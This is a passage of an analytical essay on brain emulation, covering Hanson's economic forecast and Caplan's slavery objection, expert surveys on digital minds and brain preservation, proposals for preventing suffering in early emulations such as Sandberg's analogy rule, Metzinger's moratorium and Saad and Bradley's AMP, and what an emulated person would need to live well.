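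Hanson gives the example of an emulated plumber who seems to work two hours a day. Each morning his employer makes a thousand copies of him, and each does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers a leisurely life, but each day's 22 hours of leisure come with 2,000 hours of work across all the copies, so work makes up almost 99 per cent of the plumber's total experience.

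A software developer might design the main parts of a program, then split into copies that each design one part and split again. As the copies finish testing their parts, most of them end, until one developer is left who remembers writing only a fraction of the program.

Whether ending such a copy is death depends on how the disputes about identity described earlier are resolved. Hanson expects emulations to see it as choosing not to remember part of their lives. Competition would favour people who see it that way, since those terrified of it would make fewer copies. Their acceptance would therefore be weak evidence that the practice was harmless.

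### Slow retirement

Instead of ending a worker who is no longer useful, its operators could slow it down. Hanson estimates that running costs are roughly proportional to speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster:

running cost = cost of one subjective hour × speed factor × clock hours

A subjective year therefore costs the same at any speed. Retirement is cheap for an emulation that slows down because its savings have longer to grow during each subjective month.

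Suppose an emulation works at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, and retires at a thousandth of that. Its savings double every month, roughly in line with the economy, and it pays for each month in advance. If it has saved enough for two months at human speed, it can spend half, and the other half will double in time for the next payment. The table measures costs in units of one month at human speed:

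| | At work | In retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed factor | 1,000 | 1 |
| Running cost per clock month | 1,000 | 1 |
| Subjective time in a clock month | About 83 years | 1 month |
| Savings needed to run indefinitely | 2,000 | 2 |

A worker who saved an amount equal to 1 per cent of its running cost would have the two units after about seventeen subjective years, or six days of real time.

This plan is weak because a slow retiree depends on the outside world staying stable. Based on past eras of growth, Hanson roughly estimates that the age of emulations might last only a year or two of clock time. This retiree would experience those years at human speed, while a colleague still at work would experience one or two thousand years. An emulation that had worked at human speed and then slowed down a thousandfold would experience less than 18 hours before the next upheaval.

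Retirement might also be lonely. Hanson compares retirees to ghosts, because they would not appear in the default view of shared virtual spaces. But he expects employers to copy whole teams, so friends and lovers could retire together and run at the same speed.

### Would employers choose docile slaves?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, rejects much of Hanson's forecast but accepts its central claim about wages, which applies the Malthusian model. In that model, population grows until most people earn just enough to survive. Caplan writes on Econlib that the model has failed for biological humans for centuries but makes sense once people can copy minds like software.

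His main objection is that the emulations would be slaves. He argues on Econlib (2016) that neither most humans nor the law would see them as human. At first, humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know what the worker can do. Copying removes that reason, because an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death unless they excelled, and then demand the same performance from every other copy.

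Caplan expects people to treat emulations worse than animals. In another Econlib post, he compares their likely treatment to that of video-game characters, because people's feelings about something can change abruptly when they learn it is a machine. He also thinks owners would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. According to *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, he concludes that if he is right about this, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong.

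Caplan first pointed Hanson to research on the economics of slavery, which Hanson reviewed in *The Future of Slavery*. The review breaks slavery down into separate rights over a person's pain, actions and income, all held by someone else. Hanson recounts in *Caplan Debate Status* that he found no rationale in that research for the claim that all emulations would be slaves, let alone slaves without human-like personalities. Caplan then explained his argument about copying. Hanson's book contains one answer to that argument, that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. If a free worker earns $6 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run, an owner who takes the whole wage gains only $1 an hour.

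That reply is less reassuring if wages are four times the running cost. An owner could then take three-quarters of the wage, including whatever the worker would have spent on free time. The owner might still allow some free time, but only because rested people work better.

Caplan and Hanson disagree less than they seem to about who would be copied. Like Caplan, Hanson predicts workaholics who are conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. But he expects them to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, who are seldom humble. Caplan's prediction seems more likely for routine tasks that are easy to measure, and Hanson's for work that requires initiative.

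Employers could also encourage obedience by testing emulations. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in virtual worlds that they can't tell from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave especially loyally.

### Would their lives be good?

Hanson thinks the emulations' world would do well by the utilitarian measure of how many beings find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier. But that evidence comes from people who can usually rest or change jobs, and some of them may be productive because they are happy. It is therefore weak evidence about the happiness of an emulation that wakes up in the morning, does two hours of plumbing and then ends.

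It may be cheap to spare emulations pain and hunger, but that doesn't mean their owners would do so. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes an objection from Caplan, who asks why emulations' creators wouldn't use the threat of pain, exhaustion or sudden death to make them work harder. Whether they would depends on the law, the owners' consciences and whether frightened people do good work. Competition alone could either encourage or discourage such threats.

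The emulations' own reports would also be limited evidence about whether their lives were good. If employers copied only people who were content to work twelve hours a day, the copies might truthfully say they were happy, but their answers would not show that the same life would be good for a copy of someone else. Hanson asks readers repelled by this future to see it from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. This is a fair warning against prejudice, but competition would have selected the residents whose point of view he asks readers to consider.

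### Could governments prevent it?

Governments might require anyone who makes a copy to guarantee it a decent income. Hanson thinks only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling. If one country permitted unlimited copying, its employers could undercut employers elsewhere. In his book, he says strong global coordination could prevent this but would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. In 1994 he recommended accepting emulations, or at worst taxing them, because total wealth would rise and everyone could gain.

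Hanson's own forecast suggests that regulation might be easier than his argument implies. He expects most emulations to live in a few dense, hot cities full of specialised hardware, which inspectors should be able to find. Inspectors would still have to work out what the hardware was running, and a government whose economy doubled every few weeks would have strong reasons not to look. Hanson's argument shows that weak or purely national rules would probably fail, but it doesn't rule out governments agreeing on strong ones.

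### What if designed AI comes first?

Hanson's forecast depends on there being a period in which emulations can do work that no designed AI can do more cheaply. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he explains why he expected one. He had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come towards human-level ability in that time. They typically said it had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way, without noticeable acceleration. At that rate, going from the start to human-level ability would take two to four centuries.

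Those answers came before modern language models, and the estimate now looks badly out of date. If designed AI can already do nearly every job when emulations arrive, employers may not pay even the cost of running an emulation. They would then have little reason to make a thousand copies of a plumber. People might still make emulations to extend their own lives or to study the brain. Somebody would have to support these emulations, and they would not live the working lives that Hanson describes.

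The economic derivation can therefore show that if emulations are cheap to copy, hard to improve on and free to compete, wages should fall close to the cost of running an emulation. The claims about retirement, friendship and city life need further assumptions, each of which adds uncertainty. Ten independent assumptions that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 35 per cent chance of all being true. To judge whether the first three conditions will hold, forecasters have mostly had to ask experts.

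### A survey of forecasts about digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025) report a survey of 67 people in *Futures with Digital Minds*, conducted in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

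The survey used a stricter definition of a digital mind than this report does. It had to be a computer system with subjective experience and at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, meaning that its life could go about as well or as badly as a person's. The median participant thought it 90 per cent likely that such minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that someone would ever create one. Asked about particular years, participants gave these median probabilities:

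| By the end of | Median probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Several participants lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might prevent anyone from creating digital minds, so the figures reflect that risk as well as technical difficulty.

Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely of three kinds of system to be capable of experience, with a median of 88 per cent, against 70 per cent for machine-learning systems such as language models. But when they divided 100 per cent among the possibilities for the first digital mind, the medians were 50 per cent for machine learning and 15 per cent for brain simulations. Brain simulations included those of animal brains, so the figure for a human emulation should be lower. Participants cited slow progress in brain simulation and heavy investment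 in AI. Most also thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AI that could match humans at almost all economically valuable tasks, which counts against Hanson's scenario.

Caviola and Saad also asked participants how fast the total welfare capacity of digital minds would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were two years to match a million humans, five years to match a billion and ten to match a trillion. A minority expected far slower growth, and the mean for a billion humans was 89 years, excluding those who answered "never".

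One argument for rapid growth relied on increases in computing power. If a digital mind needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a trillion of them need 10²⁷. Each year, the computing power used to train AI was growing 4.6-fold and better algorithms were making it three times as effective, a combined gain of almost fourteenfold. Only part of this gain would help emulations. A better algorithm can let a language model do the same task with less computing, but an emulation still has to reproduce the brain's own processes.

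Participants disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good overall, though they leaned slightly towards yes. Optimists expected designers to build minds that were happy or could improve themselves. Pessimists worried about mistreatment, suffering during training, and designers who ignored welfare.

A survey like this can show what informed people believe and why, but their agreement does not show that they are right. The results also depend on who is surveyed. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50 per cent among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds likely or important. They also cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and members of the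 American public gave 2050 as the median date for a 50 per cent chance of AI with subjective experience. This suggests that recruitment is less likely to explain the overall result, but the public has no special knowledge of when this might happen.

### How many digital minds?

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems with traits that people might take as signs of a mind, which avoids the question of consciousness. The traits are consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence, though a system doesn't need all five.

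Shiller estimated the number of future digital minds in two ways. The first was to list possible uses, such as virtual friends, secretaries and game characters, guess how many people would adopt each, and add up the results. The second was to project the supply of AI chips and guess what share of their computing power would go to digital minds. Together, the two methods suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, although a 95 per cent range would span several orders of magnitude.

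Counting individuals can exaggerate how much experience there would be. Shiller scores each of the five traits from 1 to 3, adds the scores, squares the total and divides by 225, so the highest possible result is 1. A virtual friend gets 14 points, which gives 0.87. But Shiller expects each friend to be active for only six hours a week. If virtual friends were minds at all, a billion of them would add up to about 36 million minds running all the time.

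In the median forecast, most digital minds are companions and assistants for consumers. The average across all scenarios depends much more on unlikely ones with huge numbers of artificial office workers or inhabitants of simulated worlds. Some of those scenarios resemble Hanson's. Shiller mentions the future in *The Age of Em* as one way AI labour might develop, alongside a future of specialised tools with no personality.

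These counts can't be converted into a number of emulations. One version of the chip-based estimate uses Llama-2 7B, a small language model, as its benchmark for computing needs. But the Fudan University team's network of simple neurons needed thousands of graphics processors, so the same supply of chips would support far fewer emulated people than chatbots.

### Could a preserved brain become an emulation?

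People who die before emulation is possible might hope to have their brains preserved and scanned later. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists whether a preserved brain would contain enough information. They surveyed 312 people in 2024, of whom 33 had published on the physical basis of memory (a response rate of 12.1 per cent) and 279 were listed in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference (7.3 per cent). The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so interest in preservation is unlikely to explain who replied.

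About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than in finer molecular details. They disagreed much more about whether anyone could recover memories from a preserved brain. Their median probability for decoding at least some memories from a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and then cold was 41 per cent, but they were split between sceptics, whose answers clustered around 10 per cent, and optimists, whose answers clustered around 75 per cent.

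The researchers then asked how likely it was that an emulation that accurately reproduced the original brain's long-term memory behaviour "could in theory be created". The median estimate was 40 per cent if its makers had a detailed map of one animal's brain but recordings only from other members of its species, and 62 per cent if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal's cells. These questions assumed excellent preservation and did not ask whether the emulation would be conscious or the same individual.

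The median participant gave a 50 per cent chance of a first emulation by about 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, and a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075. The 2125 date is imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, but it is still much later than Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s.

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports a paid online survey of 334 American physicians in October 2025. The physicians imagined an elderly patient whose brain technicians had preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with its structure intact down to the synapses. They estimated how likely it was that the brain still held much of the information needed for memory and personality, so that someone might one day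 be able to revive the patient. The median estimate was 25.5 per cent.

That figure does not show that doctors are more pessimistic than neuroscientists about emulation, because their question covered any kind of revival and depended on both whether the information survives and whether anyone could use it. Doctors more familiar with preservation gave higher estimates, perhaps because learning about it persuaded them or because those who already believed in it were more likely to learn about it. The doctors' invitation, unlike the neuroscientists', named preservation in its title, which could have attracted people with strong views. In both surveys, one of the three researchers worked for the European Biostasis Foundation, whose field is preservation.

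The physicians may be a better guide to what hospitals would allow. About 71 per cent thought doctors should be able to give dying patients drugs that prevent blood clots, so that preservatives can reach the brain. When a patient had chosen assisted dying, 44 per cent supported starting preservation after the patient lost consciousness but before the heart stopped, and 29 per cent opposed it. Starting earlier could preserve the brain better for scanning, but it would not supply the recordings made during life that raised the neuroscientists' estimate from 40 to 62 per cent.

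## Preventing suffering while emulations are being built

Before a team could turn a preserved brain into a working emulation, it would have to build many that didn't work. Each of these would model a brain that could feel pain, but with some parts missing or wrong.

The most defective emulations would probably feel nothing. MacSurfer quotes Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, as saying that activity like an epileptic seizure would suggest that an emulation was not conscious, though it would also mean the model was getting closer to something worrisome. The greater concern is later versions that are organised enough to feel something but too damaged to show it. If a model's injury-sensing cells fired too easily and its brain was not yet fully connected to its virtual muscles, it could be in constant pain while lying still. The developers would see only that it didn't move, and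 would change a setting and run it again.

They might do this thousands of times. If they tried 10,000 settings and ran each for ten minutes of the emulation's time, the runs would add up to 69 days of experience. The emulation in each run would not remember the other runs, so no individual would suffer for 69 days, but there could be 10,000 separate ten-minute episodes of suffering.

The number of neurons in a model is a poor guide to this risk. Sandberg has worried about CyberChild, Rodney Cotterill's simulated infant, which had only 21 neurons in each brain region but many regions, connected in a fairly complex network. He thinks this made it in some ways more like an organism than Spaun, a problem-solving brain model with 2.5 million neurons and hardly any body. A rule that protected only large models would miss a small one that was more like a whole animal, although it is hard to believe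 that a model with 21 neurons per region could suffer.

### Sandberg's rule for emulated animals

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. BioEdge quotes his advice to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly.

According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, he expects researchers to begin with animals whose nervous systems they know well, such as pond snails and fruit flies, before moving on to vertebrates. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so his approach is "better safe than sorry". Researchers who wrongly assume that an emulated mouse feels nothing may torture it, while those who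 wrongly assume that it feels pain may only waste some effort on its comfort. The original animal is the obvious guide to what an emulation might feel, because the emulation copies that animal's brain.

Under the rule, an experiment that is too painful for a real mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one, as IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) puts it.

Researchers could also give an emulated mouse pain relief that they can't give a real one. Drugs have side effects and wear off, but a virtual painkiller could leave out the pain signals. MacSurfer's article argues that anyone who knew enough to create a suffering brain should know enough to bypass its pain centres. That conflicts with the roadmap's hypothesis that builders could copy a brain without understanding it. Blocking signals from a virtual paw should be easy, because the body simulator can stop sending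 them. This wouldn't work for fear, or for pain that starts inside the brain because of a modelling error, since there is no incoming signal to block.

Emulations also need an adequate environment. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, which reports on a 2013 talk by Sandberg, suggests that virtual worlds like *Second Life* might bore an emulation and need enriching. Better graphics would not help an emulated mouse much, because mice rely heavily on smell and on their whiskers. A beautiful virtual meadow with no smells or textures might seem almost empty to a mouse.

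Sandberg's rule has two gaps. It applies whatever standard people already use for the original animal, and many people think laboratories treat mice badly. Existing protections were also written for animals that cost money and take up space, whereas a laboratory could run a million copies of one emulated mouse in an afternoon. The rule therefore needs to limit total subjective time across all copies, as well as what happens to each mouse. If an early emulation has serious faults, its carers should ask how they would treat a mouse with a brain injury, since a healthy mouse's needs may be a poor guide.

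Researchers may be reluctant to ask whether their simulations can suffer. Sandberg points out that institutions find it easier to treat simulations as raising no moral problem, and that once people have put something in that category, they have a motive to keep it there. The dispute over the virtual flies suggests that people are already deciding which simulations belong in it. *Can software suffer?*, his publisher's announcement of the 2014 paper, includes his call for modellers to safeguard against suffering in software.

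### Stopping, storing or repairing a flawed version

Gizmodo quotes Sandberg's warning that emulations might have rights "yet have existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. He asks when their makers should switch them off, and whether to store them indefinitely instead.

In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he also worries about emulated patients whose makers would not be allowed to switch them off. If a hospital may not end the life of a man with severe brain damage, it is hard to see why a laboratory should be allowed to delete an emulation of him with the same damage. A project that produced one such patient with every failed scan could end up supporting hundreds of them on expensive computers, each with little hope of recovery.

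If an emulation shows signs of serious distress, the best first response is to pause it, which a hospital cannot do with a patient. Pausing ends the distress at once, and the laboratory can keep a saved state in case somebody later learns how to repair the fault. But a pause that never ends amounts to deletion, and a team could use storage to put off a decision indefinitely.

Repairing an emulation could cause further suffering, because the only way to test a repair may be to run the emulation again. Suppose a scanned woman wakes with a burning pain in a leg her virtual body doesn't have. Her operators could pause her, block the signal and restart her for a few seconds while they watch her brain activity. If the activity linked to pain continued, they could pause her again and try another repair. Over twenty such attempts she would be in pain for a minute or two, whereas she might be in pain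 for days if they left her running while they searched for the fault.

The team should decide in advance when to pause an emulation, how many repairs to attempt and what to do if they all fail. After a failure, the team might want to keep the emulation running in the hope of a publishable result, or delete it to save the cost of the computers, so somebody outside the team should be able to order a pause. A person who agrees to a scan could also leave instructions, as patients now do about life support. A mouse can't leave instructions, so its carers would have to judge whether its life was worth restarting.

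### The case for human volunteers

Unlike a mouse, a person can agree to the risk beforehand and, if the emulation works well enough, explain afterwards what is wrong. If an emulated woman says that everything smells of smoke, her operators know where to look for the fault, whereas an emulated mouse with the same problem might just stop eating.

Even an emulation that couldn't speak might be able to answer questions. When doctors asked patients who seemed unconscious to imagine playing tennis, a few produced the same pattern of brain activity as healthy people. A volunteer could practise a mental signal like this before the scan, so her emulation could use it to ask for a pause.

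The main difficulty is that destructive scanning kills a living volunteer. In Live Science, Sandberg compares this to assisted suicide. People who are dying have the least to lose, but their desperation makes them easy to exploit. Scanning people who have recently died avoids killing anyone.

Consent is also weaker here than in most medical research. If the emulation is a different person from the volunteer, the volunteer accepted the risk on somebody else's behalf. Even if they are the same person, nobody could have told the volunteer what waking up in a faulty emulation would be like. The volunteer's agreement therefore should not prevent the emulation from asking to stop.

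Animal emulations would still be needed even if people volunteered to be emulated, because it would be reckless to try untested scanning methods on a human first. Infants can't volunteer, and research ethics generally lets parents enrol a child in risky research only if the child might benefit. An emulated infant wouldn't exist without the experiment, so it could hardly need the experiment as treatment. The first human emulations should therefore be of adults, even if an infant's brain turned out to be easier to scan.

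### Metzinger's comparison with impaired infants

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks nobody should take these risks yet. In a 2003 passage that Gizmodo quotes, he imagines researchers asking for money to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits so that they can study how the infants develop. An ethics committee would reject the idea with horror. Metzinger argues that the first conscious machines could be just like these infants. They would have all kinds of deficits and experience them, but nobody on any ethics committee would represent them.

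The comparison is unfair to emulation researchers in one respect, because they would be trying to avoid the deficits that the imagined geneticists want. But the researchers would know that their early versions were likely to have such deficits, and their good intentions would not reduce any suffering that resulted.

A more serious problem is that a deficit need not cause suffering. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities are happy. A faulty emulation could be content, in agony or unconscious, depending on which parts were faulty. The comparison therefore shows that the makers would be taking a grave risk with a being that could not consent, but not that the being would suffer.

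### The proposed moratorium

*Should we fear* (2018) describes Metzinger's call for a moratorium on synthetic phenomenology, the creation of conscious experience in artificial systems. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) proposes a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Under this proposal, governments could lift the ban early or extend it as evidence came in, and would meanwhile fund research on what suffering is.

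He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Artificial minds could one day far outnumber humans, and without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate the risk that they will suffer. He concludes that taking this risk would be wrong.

He also proposes four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

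1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences its states as its own.
3. Some of those states are negative, in the sense that it wants them to end.
4. It experiences these states as simply real, and cannot step back and see them as representations that its own mind has produced.

If he is right, engineers could prevent suffering by building machines that fail at least one of the conditions. For example, they might design a mind that is aware but has no sense of self. This approach would be of little use for emulations. A conscious emulation of a human would meet all four conditions because the human does, and without its sense of self, it would no longer be an emulation of that person.

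*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound and says it rests on a category error. It describes him as arguing that conscious artefacts would cause an explosion of human-like suffering, but he argues only that they might, and that this risk is enough to justify a moratorium. To defeat that argument, a critic would have to show that machines could not suffer at all, or that the chance was too small to matter.

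Other critics disagree about how far the ban should go. *Playing Brains*, which discusses a dish of living brain cells that researchers trained to play the video game *Pong*, cites Blackshaw's view that Metzinger's demands are impractical and too far-reaching, and Ladak's view that they don't go far enough because machines without sentience might have moral standing too. The paper itself favours not creating systems that might have morally relevant experiences, but suggests that stopping all related research may go too far.

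The ban would be hard to apply to emulation because people disagree about what counts as a risk. A supporter of integrated information theory could say that emulating a mouse on an ordinary server carries almost no risk of creating suffering, while a functionalist could say that it is very likely to create a mind that can suffer. Metzinger also admits that the research needed to understand suffering might be the first to produce it in a machine.

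Enforcement would also be difficult. Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and says that the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought mentioning long-term risks would spoil their marketing. He concludes that scientists will have to take most of the responsibility themselves, which may be realistic but falls far short of a global ban.

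The case for the moratorium also depends on how much good lives should count relative to suffering. Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who gives them equal weight would have to count the happy lives and medical discoveries that a ban might delay by decades against it, but might still support the ban because the danger is so poorly understood.

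### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley, the philosophers who warned about both dangerous and mistreated AI, would allow digital minds only if people can work out what those minds experience. They call this strategy Access Monitor Prevent (AMP).

The builders first ask whether the laws of nature would allow engineers to turn a conscious, rational adult human with no impairments, drugs or implants into the proposed system by small steps. Nobody has to carry out the replacement. Each step may replace at most a tenth of the system, and the fine-grained functional organisation has to stay the same throughout. If the system passes this test, Chalmers's dancing qualia argument suggests that its experiences, if it has any, are much like the human's. For example, if an emulated man's model brain is in the state that a burn produces in a person, he would then probably feel something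 like a burn.

AMP relies on a weaker assumption than functionalism. Saad and Bradley give the example of a duplicate of you made of antimatter. It might have exactly your organisation, but you and it could not swap parts, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact. A functionalist would say that the duplicate has your experiences. AMP implies nothing about the duplicate's experiences, so anyone following AMP would not create it.

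The builders then monitor the system for every sign of suffering seen in humans, including reports, behaviour and the patterns of brain activity that neuroscientists have linked to it.

**Prevent.** They keep the system out of those states by shielding it from whatever causes them or by changing how it processes painful stimuli. They are not allowed to remove its pain centre, because the result would no longer match a normal human and they would lose access to its experiences. AMP would therefore allow Sandberg's suggestion to block pain signals before they reach the brain, but not his suggestion to leave the pain systems out of the model.

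Saad and Bradley think AMP gives a moral reason to develop emulations before other digital minds, and they describe the other routes as "morally treacherous". An emulation copies the organisation of a human brain by design. Programs that follow hand-written rules, and machine-learning systems such as language models, are very unlikely to share that organisation, so people would have no comparable way to tell what these systems felt.

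This advantage depends on the dancing qualia argument, which Saad and Bradley acknowledge conflicts with most versions of integrated information theory. Someone could also accept the argument for chips that replace neurons but reject Chalmers's extension of it to programs. They would then have no reason to think AMP shows what an emulation on a server feels.

AMP fits a finished emulation of an adult much better than the work needed to build one. Its test requires a match with a normal adult human, so an early version with serious faults would fail, as would an emulated infant or mouse. Saad and Bradley leave extending AMP to animals for future work. AMP restricts only "advanced" systems, and they don't say exactly which systems count as advanced, so a fly model might be exempt. But if AMP covers emulated mice and faulty human emulations, it forbids the trial and error by which engineers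 would normally learn to build a good emulation.

Engineers also couldn't check the match by building the series of half-replaced brains, because some of those brains would be systems that AMP had not yet approved. Saad and Bradley hope that neuroscience and computer modelling will make a theoretical check possible, but a team working on an early emulation is still trying to find out how well its model matches a brain.

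Saad and Bradley suggest several ways to relax the test. Builders could compare a system with people who have unusual memories, take certain drugs or have brain implants. People with pain asymbolia, for example, feel pain without finding it unpleasant, and engineers might copy this condition without its odd side effects. Builders could also approve one small change at a time, such as a 1 per cent increase in memory, using each improved mind as the starting point for the next change. After 70 rounds, the mind would have about twice the memory. But each comparison shows only that one mind's experiences are similar to the last one's, and many small differences can add up. Saad and Bradley accept that repetition would weaken the builders' access to what the mind experiences.

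Extending the test to animals would bring AMP close to Sandberg's principle of analogy. Builders would compare an emulated mouse with a living one and look for the signs of pain that veterinary scientists already use. They would know no more about the emulation's feelings than about the living mouse's.

Preventing all suffering could also oppress an emulated adult. A system that blocked every state resembling distress might not let a widow grieve. Saad and Bradley suggest that pain a person endorses, such as a marathon runner's, may not count as suffering, and that a looser version of AMP could permit limited suffering in a worthwhile life. They leave open how to adjust it to respect the autonomy of the minds it protects.

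### Acting on a 5 per cent or a 50 per cent chance

A laboratory cannot use any of these proposals to determine how likely an emulated mouse is to feel pain, so it will have to act on a guess. How much the guess matters depends on what else the laboratory could do.

Suppose a laboratory wants to study a painful illness. It could put 200 emulated mice through an hour of the illness each, or use 40 real mice for an hour each. It could also give the emulated mice virtual painkillers that remove 90 per cent of any pain. Treat the real mice's pain as certain, and count every hour of full pain as equally bad. Then:

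expected hours of pain = chance that the mice feel pain × number of mice × hours each × share of the pain left

| What the laboratory does | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs 200 emulated mice without painkillers | 10 | 100 |
| Runs 200 emulated mice with painkillers | 1 | 10 |
| Uses 40 real mice | 40 | 40 |
| Cancels the experiment | 0 | 0 |

If the painkillers don't spoil the results, the laboratory should use them whichever estimate is right. Even if emulated mice certainly felt pain, the expected total with painkillers would be 20 hours, half that with real mice. People who disagree about consciousness could therefore agree on this precaution.

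The estimate matters if painkillers would ruin the experiment. Running the emulated mice causes a quarter as much expected pain as using real ones at 5 per cent, the same amount at 20 per cent, and two and a half times as much at 50 per cent. Cancelling the experiment causes no pain in the laboratory, but patients may lose a treatment, which the table doesn't include.

Too much caution could increase suffering here. A laboratory that treated any serious chance that emulated mice feel pain as a certainty would compare 200 hours of pain for them with 40 for real mice, and choose the real mice. If the chance was really 5 per cent, it would be causing 40 hours of certain pain to avoid an expected 10. Sandberg's rule would have the same result if a laboratory applied it this mechanically, even though IEET notes that one attraction of virtual animals is that computer simulations could replace many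 animal experiments.

*Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* describes a precautionary principle as setting a low bar of evidence for taking steps against a very serious harm. It quotes Jonathan Birch, who argues that the law should not require certainty about an animal's sentience before giving it "a degree of" protection. Under such a principle, a 5 per cent chance that an emulated mouse is sentient could be enough to require painkillers and a decent virtual cage, but not a switch to real mice.

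In *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, Long and Resnik (2025) discuss pig brains that scientists have partly revived hours after the animals died. They fear that researchers could cause such a brain to suffer without knowing it, and want all research of this kind to take precautions beyond monitoring brain activity. As with organoids, biological theories of consciousness give more reason to worry about the living tissue than about an emulation. An emulation's operators could also stop it instantly.

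The 200 emulated mice are copies of one model, so probably either all of them feel pain or none do. A 5 per cent chance of pain therefore means a 95 per cent chance of none and a 5 per cent chance of 200 hours of pain, with almost no chance of anything in between. Someone who particularly wants to avoid the worst outcome could reasonably choose the 40 real mice, despite the averages in the table. But they should then say how much certain pain they would accept to avoid that outcome, because the same reasoning could justify using 100 or even 190 real mice.

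If emulation researchers stopped work out of concern for sentience while AI companies carried on, the first digital minds would be even more likely to come from machine learning, as experts already expect. People have no good way to detect suffering in minds of that kind. Metzinger's ban would avoid this outcome, but only if it applied to AI companies too.

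## What a finished emulation of a person would need to live well

Suppose a team gets past the dangerous early versions and emulates a woman well. She remembers her life, recognises her friends and is not in pain. She could still have a bad life, because she would depend on other people for her body, companionship, privacy and every minute of running time.

Writers on emulation have between them suggested six things an emulated person would need: a suitable body and world, company that runs at a compatible speed, continued operation, mental privacy, control over being copied and edited, and freedom to leave or stop. How much each one matters depends partly on which theory of welfare is right.

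### A suitable body and world

Hedonism gives the operators of an emulated person a reason to supply her with a body and a world, since adults deprived of sensation or company soon become miserable. On desire theories, she also needs to get what she wants, which may include holding her grandchild or mending her own roof. A virtual garden satisfies her wish to garden only if she doesn't mind that it is virtual. On an objective-list theory that includes knowledge and achievement, she should also know which parts of her world are virtual and have something difficult to do in it.

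Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, find it hard to imagine many human minds staying happy in a virtual world without others to interact with. But they worry that the characters who fill such a world might be sentient. The emulated person might then hurt them, deliberately or without realising it. The characters might also suffer when that person isn't there, for instance from boredom if they experience time at a different rate.

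Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose giving every emulated person an extra sense that detects measurable signs of suffering in the characters they deal with. Once the signal passed a threshold, the person would have to stop whatever was causing it. They admit that someone could evade this rule by ordering one character to hurt another. Nobody yet knows which signs to measure. Adding a compulsory sense would also be an edit to the person's mind.

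Her operators could avoid the problem by using characters too simple to feel anything. But such characters could not be real friends, which matters on an objective-list theory. Other emulated people would be better company, as long as they had agreed to live there.

### Company at a compatible speed

If the woman runs faster than the people she talks to, she has to wait for their replies. If she runs 1,000 times faster than her brother and he takes an hour to answer a question, she waits 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Ten such exchanges would take more than a year of her life. The relationship could survive, as friendships did when letters took weeks to arrive, but she would need somebody else for everyday company.

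She could slow down to talk to him. An hour's conversation would then feel like an hour, but any friends who stayed at the higher speed would live through 42 days without her. If she slowed down for one hour a week, she would experience about nineteen years between calls.

Gizmodo's report on Sandberg's 2013 talk raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can take part in non-digital society. This right would protect someone whose operators ran her slowly to save money. At a hundredth of normal speed, an hour with her brother would feel to her like 36 seconds. The right would be less useful to an emulation whose closest friends were all fast emulations. A right to choose her speed would help her more, but no speed would suit everyone if her husband were a fast emulation and her children were human.

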